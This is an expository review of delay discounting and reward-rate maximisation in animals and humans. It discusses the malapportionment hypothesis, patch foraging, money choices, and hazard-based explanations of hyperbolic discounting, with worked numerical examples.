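The first curve falls steeply at rate β, the second falls slowly at rate δ, and ω is the weight on the first. With ω = 0.5, β = 0.5 per second and δ = 0.02 per second, a reward loses half its value in the first five seconds and a third of the remainder in the next 15.

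The model applies this curve to all future rewards, not just the next one. A long post-reward delay therefore matters because it postpones all later rewards, and the model works without assuming that the rat misjudges any interval. As the two discount rates approach zero, the model becomes long-term rate maximisation.

A discount function fitted to a rat's behavior in one task only partly predicted its behavior in the other. Kane and colleagues fitted the model to some of the data from each task and tested it on the rest. The version fitted to foraging predicted foraging better than the version fitted to choices between two offers for all eight rats, and it also predicted those choices better for three of them. The version fitted to choices between two offers predicted less overharvesting than the rats showed. The monkeys, however, overharvested less than their choices between two offers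 implied.

Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers estimate discounting. Blanchard and Hayden estimated the discount rate, k, from the next reward alone and then applied it to a series of future rewards. Kane and colleagues found that counting future rewards lowers the estimated rate, and a lower k would have brought the predictions closer to the monkeys' behaviour. In the rats, however, counting future rewards did not improve predictions from one task to the other.

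### The malapportionment hypothesis

Sutlief and colleagues agree with the researchers who find that animals are good at deciding whether to take or leave an offer but impatient when choosing between two. Their malapportionment hypothesis is that one mistake produces both patterns: animals know the reward rates of an offer and of the time outside it, but give too little weight to the time outside.

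The hypothesis works because the two decisions need different information. To take or leave an offer, an animal only has to compare its rate, r/t, with the outside rate, ρ_out. To choose between two offers, it also has to know how its time would be divided under each. Suppose it counts only a fraction ω of its outside time and the same fraction of its outside reward. It will then estimate the global rate with an offer as

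(r + ω ρ_out T_out) / (t + ω T_out)

A small ω pulls this estimate towards the offer's own rate. That favours SS whenever SS has the higher rate of its own.

Sutlief and colleagues use an SS reward of 2 units after 2.5 seconds and an LL reward of 4.75 units after 8 seconds, with ten seconds outside. Suppose that the animal earns 3 units in those ten seconds. The true global rates are

SS: (2 + 3) / (2.5 + 10) = 0.40
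LL: (4.75 + 3) / (8 + 10) = 0.43

so the animal should choose LL. If it counts a quarter of its outside time and reward, the estimates become

SS: (2 + 0.75) / (2.5 + 2.5) = 0.55
LL: (4.75 + 0.75) / (8 + 2.5) = 0.52

and it chooses SS. But it still knows that the outside rate is 0.3 units a second, and that SS and LL yield 0.8 and 0.59. It will therefore correctly accept either offer when it comes alone. If the outside rate rose to 0.7, it would correctly refuse LL and accept SS.

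Other mistakes can also make the animal choose SS. The table applies several to the same example, each by a factor of four.

| What the animal misjudges | Estimated global rate with SS / LL | Choice | SS alone | LL alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 / 0.43 | LL | take | take |
| Outside time, too short | 1.00 / 0.74 | SS | leave | leave |
| Outside reward, too large | 1.12 / 0.93 | SS | leave | leave |
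| Time of the offer, too long | 0.25 / 0.18 | SS | leave | leave |
| Reward of the offer, too small | 0.28 / 0.23 | SS | leave | leave |
| Outside time and reward, both too small | 0.55 / 0.52 | SS | take | take |
| Time and reward of the offer, both too large | 0.55 / 0.52 | SS | take | take |

The four mistakes in the middle of the table distort either the offer's rate or the outside rate, so the animal refuses offers it should accept. The opposite mistakes would make it accept offers it should refuse, and would not make it impatient. Only the last two rows combine impatient choices with correct take-or-leave decisions.

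Smaller mistakes are harder to rule out. Suppose the animal remembers all 3 units of outside reward but counts only 7 of the 10 seconds outside. Its estimates for SS and LL are then 0.53 and 0.52, so it chooses SS. It puts the outside rate at 0.43 instead of 0.3, but it still accepts both SS and LL when they come alone. It would wrongly reject only offers that yield between 0.3 and 0.43 units a second. An animal that judged both rates correctly would have to ignore more than 60% of its outside time and reward before it switched to SS. The claim that take-or-leave decisions are optimal therefore supports malapportionment only if experimenters have tested offers slightly better than the outside rate.

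In many laboratory experiments, the animal earns nothing between choices, so the outside rate is zero no matter how badly the animal judges the time. Malapportionment then makes the same predictions as simple underestimation of outside time. If the outside time consists only of a post-reward delay, malapportionment also matches the heuristic model that Blanchard and colleagues fitted to monkeys in 2013. Sutlief and colleagues expect the models' predictions to differ when animals earn substantial rewards elsewhere, because an animal that underestimated the outside time but remembered all the outside reward would overestimate the outside rate.

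### Telling malapportionment from simpler mistakes

The magnitude effect is one way to separate these explanations. Sutlief and colleagues predict that malapportionment makes discounting steeper but the magnitude effect smaller. The table uses an earlier example, with rewards of 10 and 20 units after a delay of 50, an outside time of 100 and an outside reward of 5.

| What the animal counts | Fraction of 10 remaining | Fraction of 20 remaining | Difference |
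|---|---|---|---|
| All outside time and reward | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.083 |
| Half of the time and half of the reward | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.063 |
| Half of the time and all of the reward | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.125 |

Both mistakes make the animal less patient, but the magnitude effect shrinks in one case and grows in the other. The sign effect should follow the same pattern. An experimenter could therefore distinguish the two mistakes without take-or-leave decisions, if the animal earned a known amount between choices.

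Sutlief and colleagues also predict that preferences will reverse later than a rate maximiser's would. In the earlier example with two unrewarded seconds between choices, the rate maximiser switched from SS to LL when the experimenter added 1.5 seconds to both delays. An animal that counted only one of the two seconds would switch at 2.5 seconds. This prediction cannot distinguish malapportionment from simple underestimation of time, because the animal earns nothing between choices.

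### Where the error might come from

An *eLife* reviewer asked where malapportionment comes from, and how to tell whether an animal is underestimating the time outside an offer or overestimating the time inside it. Choices alone cannot settle the second question, because the last two rows of the table of mistakes give identical estimates. An experimenter would need to measure separately how the animal timed each period. Sutlief and colleagues say that a rigorous test of their hypothesis will require entirely new experiments.

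They suggest that evolution favoured learning the reward rates of activities over learning how much time each takes up. This restates the pattern more than it explains it. Animals may fail to connect post-reward delays with the choices that led to them, but they would then lose track of time and not food, overestimate the outside rate, and refuse good offers. To keep the rate correct, an animal would have to forget time and food in equal proportion, or store the rate itself and then give it too little weight.

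Another reviewer objected that take-or-leave decisions are not always optimal, and gave overharvesting as an example. Sutlief and colleagues replied that leaving a patch is a third kind of decision, because the animal is deciding whether to continue something it has already begun. Their theory covers only the decision to begin.

The distinction is reasonable, but it removes some of the best evidence for the contrast they want to explain. The experiments in which researchers gave jays, monkeys, rats and people the same trade-off in two forms all used patches. Without them, the case for optimal take-or-leave decisions rests mainly on studies of which prey animals accept, including Blanchard and Hayden's 2014 experiment with monkeys.

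If the theory did extend to patches, Kane and colleagues' results would be hard to reconcile with it. Doubling all the rewards and delays changes neither the reward rates nor the share of time each activity takes. An animal with a fixed ω should therefore have behaved the same way, but the rats stayed longer. A discounter would stay longer, because doubling the delays puts the rewards at the next patch further away. TIMERR could also explain the change if the look-back window stayed the same length while the delays doubled.

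However, Kane and colleagues did not test malapportionment directly. Some of their models assumed that rats underestimate the post-reward delay or overestimate the wait before a reward, but none reduced outside time and outside reward together. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting fitted best among the models they tested, but this does not show how well a malapportionment model would have fitted.

In another, more recent patch study from Hussain Shuler's laboratory, Sutlief and colleagues (2026) observed mice that moved between two ports (*Accumulation of neural state transitions in dorsomedial striatum predicts patch foraging decisions*). Rewards at the first port became rarer the longer a mouse stayed, while the second gave four rewards in either five or ten seconds. The mice left the first port sooner when the second gave rewards faster, as a rate maximiser should. But their departures depended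 heavily on the time since the last reward, whereas a rate maximiser would have decided when to leave by how long it had been at the port.

The researchers also reported that the mice generally stayed too long. A reviewer pointed out that the researchers had not tested this statistically, and they agreed to do so. The mice never had to choose between two delayed rewards, so the experiment cannot show whether animals that judge reward rates correctly still divide their time wrongly.

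## People choosing between sums of money

A mouse feeding at one port cannot collect rewards at another, but someone who has agreed to wait a year for $100 can go to work as usual. If that person would still rather have $50 today, anyone using the rate account to explain the choice has to identify what the person would have given up by waiting.

### Earning during the wait

The opportunity cost of time drops out if a chooser can keep earning at the outside rate while waiting for a reward r. The global rate is then

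ρ_out + r/(t + T_out)

With an immediate reward v instead, it would be ρ_out + v/T_out. Setting the two equal gives

v = r/(1 + t/T_out)

The chooser still discounts, because waiting makes each cycle longer. Under this formula, $100 in a year is worth $20 now if T_out is three months, $50 if it is one year and about $91 if it is ten years. Someone who takes $50 now over $100 in a year is behaving as if T_out were less than a year.

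Sutlief and colleagues attribute people's greater patience to this lack of an opportunity cost. But many animals in experiments get no food between trials, so the same formula applies to them. If a reward loses half its value in seconds for pigeons and in months for people, then under the formula nearly all of that difference comes from T_out.

For a pigeon, T_out is the gap between offers. It could be the same for a person if accepting the $100 delayed the next offer, but someone waiting for a cheque due next year can still receive other offers this year. If accepting did delay the next offer, and the gap were six months, taking $50 each time would bring in $100 a year, and waiting a year for $100 each time would bring in about $67. If the choice will never come up again, T_out is infinite and the $100 keeps its full value.

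TIMERR avoids this problem, because a person has a past to look back on even if the choice will never recur. But it matches the median answers to Thaler's $15 question only if the look-back window grows with the delay, from three months for a one-month delay to five months for a one-year delay and 21 months for a ten-year delay.

Another possibility is that people answer one-off questions with a rule that evolved for repeated choices. Kacelnik suggested this in 1997, and Adamou, Berman and colleagues share his view in *Microfoundations of Discounting* (2019). This explains the shape of the discount curve better than its steepness. If people applied the rule with an interval of one hour between meals, they would value $100 in a year at about one cent. So they would have to keep the form of the rule but use a far longer timescale to suit the question.

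### Interest, the opportunity cost of money

Waiting for a payment may not use up any working time, but the person goes without the $50, which could be earning interest in a savings account. The lost interest is an opportunity cost of money, not of time, so it depends on the size of the sum and the interest rate rather than the person's hourly earnings.

Waiting a year for $50 costs little in lost interest. At the riskless rate of 3% a year that Adamou and colleagues use in their examples, $50 grows to about $51.50 in a year. Interest is therefore a reason to choose $50 now over $51 next year, but not over $100. Someone who would use the $50 to pay off a credit card that charges 25% would save $12.50 in interest, which is still far less than the extra $50 they would get by waiting.

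People's measured discount rates are much higher than interest on savings. Matousek, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Individual Discount Rates*, combined estimates from many experiments and corrected for researchers' tendency to publish results that look plausible. The corrected mean was 33% a year, compared with 3% in the example. At that rate, a person would want at least $66.50 in a year to give up $50 now, so they would accept the $100. Thaler's respondents were far less patient, typically asking for $50 in a year in place of $15 now.

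The gap is puzzling because someone who wants to spend money today does not have to take the smaller payment. They could borrow $50 at 20%, wait for the $100, repay $60 and keep $40. Anyone who can borrow and save freely should choose the payment worth more at market rates, then decide separately when to spend it. *Arbitrage Or Narrow Bracketing?* (Andreoni, Gravert and colleagues, 2018) points out that if participants in experiments compared each offer with the market, their choices would reveal the interest rates available to them and nothing about their patience. If they considered each choice in isolation, they might not think of market rates.

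Average discount rates of 33% suggest that many people do not compare the offers with market interest rates, or cannot borrow on reasonable terms. Some experiments have found rates much closer to the market's, so the result probably depends on the participants and on how the experimenter asks.

People treat money differently from things they consume. In *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang estimated how much less people value a reward just because it is not immediate, on top of ordinary exponential discounting. The reduction was about 6% for money and 25% for other rewards. This makes sense if people can partly make up for a late payment by borrowing or using savings, which they cannot do for a late meal.

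A high measured discount rate may also reflect what people expect the payment to be worth when it arrives. Tannira and Bettencourt show that slower growth in a reward has the same effect on choice as faster discounting. A person who expects prices to rise by 10% would need $55 next year to buy what $50 buys today. An experimenter who ignored this would record a discount rate of 10% for someone with no preference about when to spend.

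### Maximising the growth of wealth

Adamou and colleagues include the opportunity costs of both time and money in one model. They assume that people choose whichever payment makes their wealth grow faster, and that both payments are certain to arrive. The predicted choice depends on how wealth grows and on when the person can choose again.

A shorter job brings the next opportunity forward only if the worker doesn't have to wait for a fixed time to choose again. For example, Denise, a day labourer, picks one job each evening for the following day. A shorter job gets her home earlier, but she still can't choose again until evening. Fiona, a freelancer, can take only one project at a time and starts the next as soon as she finishes, so a shorter project lets her start the next one sooner.

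H is the wait until the earlier payment, D is the further wait until the later one, and i is the interest rate. The last column of the table gives the payment in one year that each chooser would consider equal to $100 in two years, at 3% interest.

| When the next choice comes | How wealth grows | Discount function | Equivalent of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a fixed time, as for Denise | Steady income | None | $100 |
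| At a fixed time | Compound interest | e^(−iD) | $97.04 |
| After the chosen payment, as for Fiona | Steady income | 1/(1 + D/H) | $50 |
| After the chosen payment | Compound interest | e^(−iD)/(1 + D/H) | $48.52 |

The formula in the last row is an approximation for payments that are small compared with the person's wealth.

Someone waiting for a cheque is in Denise's position, since the cheque does not affect when other opportunities arrive. Under the model, that person should discount the cheque by no more than the rate of interest. The model produces hyperbolic discounting only for someone in Fiona's position, whose payment comes from work that keeps her from doing anything else.

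Even for Fiona, the hyperbola fails when the earlier payment is immediate. H is then zero, and $50 today implies an infinite rate of growth, so she should prefer it to any later sum. Adamou and colleagues call this a loss of realism. Their growth rates describe what would happen if the person kept repeating the choice, which makes little sense when each repetition takes no time.

With compound interest, the choice also depends on how much money the person already has. For someone with wealth W, a payment P at time t implies a growth rate of

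g = i + (1/t) × ln(1 + P/(W e^(it)))

In an example from the paper, a person can have $1,000 in one year or $2,500 in two, and earns 3% interest on savings. If she starts with $500, the growth rates are

$1,000: 0.03 + ln(1 + 1,000/515) = 1.11 a year
$2,500: 0.03 + ½ × ln(1 + 2,500/531) = 0.90 a year

so she takes the $1,000. If she starts with $5,500, the rates are 0.19 and 0.21, and she waits for the $2,500. The switch comes at about $2,277.

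The advice to the poorer person is hard to defend. After two years, she would have $1,561 if she took the $1,000 and $3,031 if she took the $2,500. Even if she could choose again after one year, a second $1,000 would bring her total to only $2,561. For her wealth to keep growing at 1.11 a year, she would need a payment of about $3,030 in the second year. The model in effect assumes that her opportunities grow in proportion to her wealth.

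Adamou and colleagues cite evidence that richer people discount less steeply. One study found that people with low discount rates were consistently higher in the wealth distribution, and another found that people with higher incomes discounted less steeply. Both results fit the model, but patient people also save more, so patience could have caused the wealth.

The income result counts against one version of the opportunity-cost account, in which people price a year's delay at what they earn in a year. If they did, people with higher incomes should discount more steeply.

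### Waiting in real time

Experimenters can make a delay take up people's time by having them sit through it. Sutlief and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Koji Jimura and colleagues in which people chose between drinks and actually waited for them. The participants discounted far more steeply than people usually do in questionnaires, as the rate account predicts if waiting keeps them from pursuing other rewards. They also discounted small drinks more steeply than large ones.

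However, the reward had changed along with the wait, and thirst may have made people impatient. *Humans Can Adopt Optimal Discounting Strategy under Real-Time Constraints* describes an earlier experiment by Forzano and Logue that supports this explanation. Their participants chose more impulsively when they received juice after each choice than when they earned points to exchange for juice at the end.

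Experiments that pay money at the end of the session avoid the problem, because participants who choose a smaller reward do not receive the money any sooner. Someone who simply disliked waiting for money would have no reason to choose the smaller reward, but a rate maximiser would if it left time to earn more.

Nicolas Schweighofer and colleagues ran such an experiment with 20 men in *Humans Can Adopt Optimal Discounting Strategy*. On each trial, the men chose between a white square worth 5 yen and a yellow square worth 20. Part of each square was black, and they had to fill in the black area step by step to earn the money. This took roughly 1 to 4 seconds for the white square and 4 to 14 for the yellow one, varying from trial to trial, and the black area showed how long each would take. The men had 1,050 seconds in total, so time spent on one square left less for the others.

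Each man's choices gave a line relating the delay to 5 yen to the delay at which he found 20 yen equally attractive. The line's slope should be 4, the ratio of the rewards, if he discounted according to Mazur's hyperbola, and 1 if he discounted exponentially. The average slope was 1.1. The exponential curve fitted better than the hyperbola overall, and a more flexible function that can take either form was purely exponential for 14 of the 20 men. Two men had slopes above 3, close to the hyperbola's 4.

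A theory that derives hyperbolic discounting from reward rate still predicts this result for this task. A rate maximiser should take the 20 yen if the extra 15 yen, divided by the extra waiting time, exceeds the global reward rate. Only the difference between the delays matters, so the line has a slope of 1. Rate maximisation produces a hyperbola when every trial is alike, because a longer delay then lowers the global rate. Here the global rate depended on the whole mixture of trials, so the delays on any one trial barely affected it.

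A participant might choose between 5 yen after 3 seconds and 20 yen after 12, with the usual 1.5 seconds before the next trial. If this trial repeated forever, the large reward would be better, bringing in 1.48 yen a second compared with 1.11 for the small one. But participants earned an average of 1,840 yen, or 1.75 yen a second. At that rate, the nine extra seconds of waiting are worth 15.8 yen, slightly more than the extra 15 yen, so it is better to take the 5 yen and move on.

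Schweighofer and colleagues also calculated the line that would earn the most, without assuming any discount function. Its slope was exactly 1, and they put the matching exponential decay rate at 0.25 per second, close to the men's average of 0.26. This is some of the best evidence that people can adjust their patience to suit the task, although the men had practised for a full session and could see the delays.

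Exponential discounting and subtracting the value of the time from each reward give the same slope for the one pair of amounts the experiment used, so the result does not establish that people discounted exponentially in their heads. Adding a choice between 10 and 25 yen would help to separate the explanations. The extra reward would still be 15 yen, so a rate maximiser would accept the same extra wait as before, while an exponential chooser with a decay rate of 0.26 per second would accept 3.5 seconds instead of 5.3.

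### Learning the delays from experience

People did less well when they had to discover the delays themselves. Seinstra, Sellitto and Kalenscher (2017), in *Rate maximization and hyperbolic discounting in human experiential intertemporal decision making*, analysed 81 people's choices between 5 and 10 cents. Coloured circles stood for the options, and participants learned from experience what each colour meant. The delays stayed the same within each block of trials, and each block lasted a fixed time. Participants also did a patch version of the task, with broadly similar results.

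The table shows the six blocks. The rates, in cents per second, include the five-second interval between trials. The last column gives the share of participants who would choose the better option if they followed Mazur's hyperbola with their fitted k.

| Delay to 5 cents | Delay to 10 cents | Rate with 5 cents / 10 cents | Better option | Share with a suitable k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 5 s | 0.63 / 1.00 | 10 cents | all |
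| 3 s | 10 s | 0.63 / 0.67 | 10 cents | 78% |
| 3 s | 15 s | 0.63 / 0.50 | 5 cents | 46% |
| 9 s | 11 s | 0.36 / 0.63 | 10 cents | all |
| 9 s | 21 s | 0.36 / 0.38 | 10 cents | 80% |
| 9 s | 31 s | 0.36 / 0.28 | 5 cents | 52% |

Participants typically chose the option with the higher rate 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They most often erred by being too patient, as about half had a k too low to favour the 5 cents when it was the better choice.

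Some of that patience may have been justified. Seinstra and colleagues calculated their rates without the two seconds that each reward stayed on the screen or the time that participants took to decide. In the block with delays of 3 and 15 seconds, the 10 cents becomes the better option once the time outside the delay exceeds nine seconds, so a participant who took more than two seconds over each decision was right to wait for it.

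Seinstra and colleagues report that rate maximisation fitted the choices better than hyperbolic discounting. On their index of fit, where lower is better, the median score was 26.00 for the rate model and 27.37 for the hyperbolic model. The index adds at least two points for each extra parameter, and the hyperbolic model has one more, so the penalty could account for the whole difference. The result shows that the rate model fitted the choices about as well with one fewer parameter.

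The table also helps to explain why steeper discounters came closer to maximising their reward rate. Nearly everyone was patient enough in the blocks where waiting gave the higher reward rate, so steeper discounters had an advantage in the other two. With a different set of delays, the correlation could have disappeared or reversed. In any case, a participant's k did not predict how much they earned. These results weakly support the idea that hyperbolic discounting evolved because it raises reward rate.

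The same people also completed a questionnaire of 27 hypothetical choices between a smaller sum now (€11 to €80) and a larger sum (€25 to €85) after one week to six months. Their median k was 0.01 per day, compared with 0.10 per second in the standard waiting task. At these rates, money lost half its value after 100 days in the questionnaire and after ten seconds in the waiting task. People with a high k in one did not reliably have a high k in the other.

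A fixed level of patience cannot explain such a large change. The rate account can explain the laboratory figure, because participants spent at least seven seconds of each trial outside the delay, so 1/T_out would be about 0.14 per second or a little less. It cannot explain the 100 days in the same way, because nothing in the questionnaire repeated every 100 days.

A more direct test is to change how much people can earn and see whether they become less willing to wait. *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence* reports an experiment in which 50 people earned money from tokens in five-minute blocks. Each token was worth one cent at first and rose to 15 cents after an unpredictable delay. Participants could wait for the rise or cash in the token at once and go on to the next. They were less willing to wait when the reward rate was high, as expected if people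 take into account the money they could earn in that time.

### What counts as time preference

Economists use the term time preference for a preference for earlier rewards that remains after practical reasons, such as interest or lost earnings, are set aside. The *eLife* reviewer who objected that many studies already isolate time preference also noted that people can often do other things while they wait. If people do not discount because of lost earnings, a theory about lost earnings does not show that their discounting is rational.

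Sutlief and colleagues replied that the apportionment cost would remain, and that they would use the term only for discounting that a full account of rate maximisation does not explain.

That definition works in the laboratory, where the experimenter sets the time between choices and can calculate what a rate maximiser would do. By this measure, Schweighofer's participants showed almost no remaining discounting. But the reply holds only if waiting delays the next opportunity. In most questions about money, waiting doesn't do that, so there is no apportionment cost and the reviewer's objection stands. If interest is 3% and people discount at 33%, reward rate explains none of the other 30 percentage points.

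## Telling reward-rate, exponential and hazard explanations apart

Two older explanations might account for the discounting that reward rate does not. People and animals may simply prefer earlier rewards, as Samuelson's exponential curve allows, or they may doubt that a delayed reward will ever arrive. These explanations overlap a good deal with reward-rate maximisation, and many familiar findings fit more than one of the three, although writers often present the older two as alternatives to it.

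### Discounting every reward to come

An exponential chooser multiplies a reward r at delay t by e^(−δt). Here δ is the rate at which value falls per second, but in Samuelson's notation it was the fraction that remained. Comparisons with rate maximisation usually apply this curve only to the next reward, whereas Samuelson's model adds up the discounted value of everything the chooser will receive. Namboodiri and colleagues write both goals over a future of length T. Discounted utility discounts each reward according to its delay and adds the results, while the foraging version adds the undiscounted rewards and divides by T. If the chooser doesn't discount and T is fixed, both goals rank every plan in the same order.

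Suppose a chooser takes the same option every time and earns nothing elsewhere. The reward arrives after t seconds, and again every t + T_out seconds after that, so the stream is worth

r e^(−δt) + r e^(−δ(2t + T_out)) + r e^(−δ(3t + 2T_out)) + …

Each term is the previous one multiplied by e^(−δ(t + T_out)), which gives the sum

r e^(−δt) / (1 − e^(−δ(t + T_out)))

As δ approaches zero, the top of the fraction approaches r, and the bottom becomes approximately δ(t + T_out). The value is then close to

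(1/δ) × r/(t + T_out)

Since 1/δ is the same for every option, the chooser ranks them by r/(t + T_out), the global reward rate.

The table applies this to the repeated choice between 2.5 units after 2.5 seconds (SS) and 5 units after 8.5 seconds (LL), with six unrewarded seconds between choices. The rate maximiser takes LL, which yields 0.345 units a second, compared with 0.294 for SS.

| δ per second | Next reward alone, SS / LL | Choice | Whole stream, SS / LL | Choice |
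|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.44 / 4.59 | LL | 29.9 / 34.0 | LL |
| 0.05 | 2.21 / 3.27 | LL | 6.37 / 6.34 | SS |
| 0.1 | 1.95 / 2.14 | LL | 3.40 / 2.79 | SS |
| 0.2 | 1.52 / 0.91 | SS | 1.86 / 0.97 | SS |

A chooser that discounts the whole stream switches to SS when δ reaches about 0.0485 per second, a rate that halves a reward's value in 14 seconds. Below that rate, it makes the same choice as the rate maximiser. Someone who discounts money at 33% a year has a δ of about a hundred-millionth per second, and would behave like a rate maximiser in any experiment with delays of seconds unless the two options were almost exactly tied.

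For small δ, discounting lowers LL's value relative to SS's by a fraction of roughly δ × (t_LL − t_SS)/2, in addition to the effect of the difference in reward rate. LL's rate is 17% higher here, so only a fairly steep discount rate would offset that advantage. If LL's rate were only 2% higher, a δ of about 0.007 would be enough.

A chooser that considers only the next reward keeps taking LL until δ reaches 0.116. So when δ is between 0.0485 and 0.116, looking further ahead makes an exponential chooser less patient. This is because each SS choice brings all later rewards forward by six seconds, an advantage that a chooser considering only the next reward doesn't count. If the experimenter makes every trial the same length, the advantage disappears and both choosers switch to SS at 0.116.

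The stream discounter also produces a curve that looks hyperbolic. If we ask what immediate reward, repeated every T_out seconds, would be worth as much as the delayed one, the discount function is

D(t) = (1 − e^(−δT_out)) / (e^(δt) − e^(−δT_out))

With six seconds outside the delay and a δ of 0.02 per second, a reward keeps 0.47 of its value after a six-second delay and 0.19 after 20 seconds. The rate maximiser's hyperbola gives 0.50 and 0.23, while the exponential curve for a single reward gives 0.89 and 0.67. An observer who measured this chooser's indifference points would probably reject exponential discounting, even though the chooser discounts every reward exponentially.

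Exponential discounting and rate maximisation therefore conflict much less than their curves suggest. Most of the disagreement comes from applying exponential discounting to a single reward but calculating the reward rate over a whole series of rewards.

This does not completely reconcile the accounts, because animals in experiments are too impatient. In *The Adaptive Nature of Impulsivity*, Stevens and Stephens (2010) discuss a model of this kind that Stephens proposed in 2002. The model can produce preference reversals, but it matches the strength of animals' preference for immediate food only at very high discount rates, and at those rates the reversals disappear.

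The earlier example with two unrewarded seconds between choices shows why. A rate maximiser switches from SS to LL when the experimenter adds 1.5 seconds to both delays on every trial. A stream discounter switches when the added delay reaches 4.1 seconds if its δ is 0.05, and 12.8 seconds if its δ is 0.1. If its δ is above 0.116, it never switches. With a very long added delay, both cycles are almost equally long, and the choice depends only on whether 5 units are worth waiting six extra seconds for.

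### Doubting that the reward will arrive

A squirrel that leaves a nut for next week may find it gone. If the risk of loss, or hazard, is a constant λ per day, the nut survives t days with probability e^(−λt). A squirrel that multiplies the nut's value by this probability will discount exponentially, even if the risk of theft is its only reason not to wait.

In 1998, the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou considered a chooser that does not know the hazard. Suppose half of all hiding places have a hazard of 0.01 per day and the other half 0.3, and the squirrel can't tell which kind it has used. The first day's delay reduces the chance of finding the nut by 13%. After ten days, one more day reduces it by only 2%, because a nut that has lasted that long is probably in a safe place. The average of the two exponential curves falls quickly at first and then slowly, as Mazur's hyperbola does.

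To get the hyperbola exactly, the chooser must regard low hazards as more likely than high ones in a particular pattern. Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, set out the calculation. If the chooser's beliefs about λ follow the exponential distribution (1/k) e^(−λ/k), the average chance of survival is

∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

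where the integral runs over all hazards from zero upwards. The fitted k is then the average hazard that the chooser expects.

Tannira and Bettencourt use a more flexible family of beliefs, which gives

D(t) = (1 + kt/n)^(−n)

Here n measures how sure the chooser is about the hazard. With n = 1 the curve is Mazur's hyperbola, and as n increases it approaches an exponential. If this account is right, animals with long experience of one fixed hazard should stop discounting hyperbolically. Rate maximisation gives no reason to expect that change.

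The hazard account also explains why people can prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but switch to the $110 when both payments are a month further away. Someone unsure of the payer's reliability should expect an extra day to add less risk after a month than at the start. Reward-rate accounts have trouble explaining this reversal when the choice comes up only once.

Changes of mind during a wait cannot separate the reward-rate and hazard accounts. A chooser who sees that the reward is still there after s seconds should lower its expected hazard from k to k/(1 + ks). A rate maximiser's k follows the same formula, falling from 1/T_out to 1/(T_out + s). In both cases, the discount curve flattens just enough to keep the original choice.

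A more direct test is to ask people how likely they think a delayed reward is to arrive. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* divides Sozou's account into two assumptions, that this perceived probability falls hyperbolically with delay and that people value the reward at its expected value. If both hold, a dislike of waiting itself plays no part in valuation, so a person's probability estimates should fall with the same k as their valuations.

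A hazard explanation would often require extreme distrust. The median k in Seinstra and colleagues' questionnaire was 0.01 per day, so the typical participant would have to believe that money promised in 100 days had only a 50% chance of arriving. Luhmann and Bixter (2014), in *Subjective Hazard Rates Rationalize "Irrational" Temporal Preferences*, base their explanation on perceived hazards, which need not match the real ones. But unless researchers measure those perceptions separately, calling k a perceived hazard only relabels it.

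### Why the real hazards seem too small

Death is the hazard mentioned most often in evolutionary explanations of discounting, but it is far too rare to account for most of the discounting observed. Mell, Baumard and André (2019), in *Time is money*, cite a comparison based on survey data from 53 countries. People discounted rewards by an average of 46% over a year, while their average risk of dying was 0.148% a year, about 300 times smaller. Tannira and Bettencourt put the gap in people and animals at one to two orders of magnitude, and even a tenfold gap would leave most discounting unexplained.

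Evolution could favor a discount rate higher than the mortality rate, because a child born later makes up a smaller share of a growing population. Tannira and Bettencourt calculate that a population with human-like birth and death rates would grow by about 1.8% a year. This is much larger than the mortality rate above but still far below 46%.

Animals also lose food to rivals, bad weather and escaping prey. Stevens and Stephens say that hardly anyone has measured how these interruptions are distributed over time. They add that the rates needed to explain animals' impatience are probably much higher than those in nature. To explain the choices of the monkeys whose k was 0.22 to 0.48 per second, juice would need an even chance of disappearing within two to five seconds.

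In *The discounting-by-interruptions hypothesis*, Henly, Ostdiek and colleagues (2008) tested the idea with captive blue jays by varying how often interruptions occurred and how long they lasted. The birds' choices did not support the hypothesis. Stevens and Stephens report that King and Logue had also failed to make people more impatient by interrupting them. The jays might have inherited a fixed expectation of danger that a few weeks in a laboratory could not change. That would reconcile the results with the hazard account, but then experiments on current hazards could not test it.

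Mell and colleagues propose a reason to prefer earlier food that involves no risk. A young animal can use food to grow, and a larger body helps it gather more food or stay alive. If the food comes later, the animal loses the benefit of the extra growth in the meantime. In their model, when mortality does not depend on size, the animal stops growing once the return on another unit of body weight falls to the mortality rate. Until then the return is higher, so food loses value with delay faster than it would from mortality alone.

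This is an opportunity cost of the reward itself, like interest on money, and it is largest for the poorest people. Mell and colleagues give the example of a television character who needs to eat now and has no use for trades that should turn his phone, worth $90, into $800 eight months later. Unlike lost income, this cost can explain why people in poverty discount more steeply.

Comparisons between species seem to show the opposite. Stevens and Stephens report that bonobos, which live where food is plentiful, were less patient than chimpanzees, whose food is scarcer. Reward rate explains this if each species has adapted to what an hour of foraging usually brings. The two patterns are compatible, because one concerns how much an individual already owns and the other how much its surroundings provide. However, the two species differ in many other ways that could also explain the difference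 in patience.

### Waiting while the reward grows

Tannira and Bettencourt put all these explanations into one framework. They write the value of a reward collected at time t as R(t) × G(t), where R is the size of the reward and G is the discount function. R usually grows with waiting and G shrinks. If γ_R is the proportional growth rate of the reward and γ_G is the discount rate, the rule is to wait while

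γ_R > γ_G

and to collect when the two become equal.

If a reward grows from zero by one unit per unit of time, its proportional growth rate at time t is 1/t, so a chooser with a constant discount rate of 0.05 should collect it at t = 20. Offered the reward at 15 or 20, the chooser waits, because the reward grows by a factor of 1.33 while discounting shrinks its value by a factor of 1.28. Offered it at 20 or 25, the chooser takes it at 20, because it would then grow by a factor of only 1.25. The choices differ because the reward's proportional growth slows while the discount rate stays the same, though an observer might conclude that the chooser had become less patient.

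The choice depends on the difference between the discount rate and the rate at which the chooser expects the reward to grow, so slower growth looks the same as faster discounting. A single choice therefore can't separate how the chooser discounts from how they expect the reward to change. Tannira and Bettencourt suggest that food should appear to lose value faster than money even if people discount both at the same rate, because food spoils and money can earn interest.

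Uncertain growth has a similar effect on someone who dislikes risk. If a reward grows at an average rate g with volatility σ, and η measures the chooser's aversion to risk, the growth rate that counts is

g − ησ²/2

With average growth of 6%, volatility of 20% and an η of 2, this comes to 2%. Someone with a discount rate of 3% would therefore refuse to wait, even though the reward's average growth rate is twice their discount rate.

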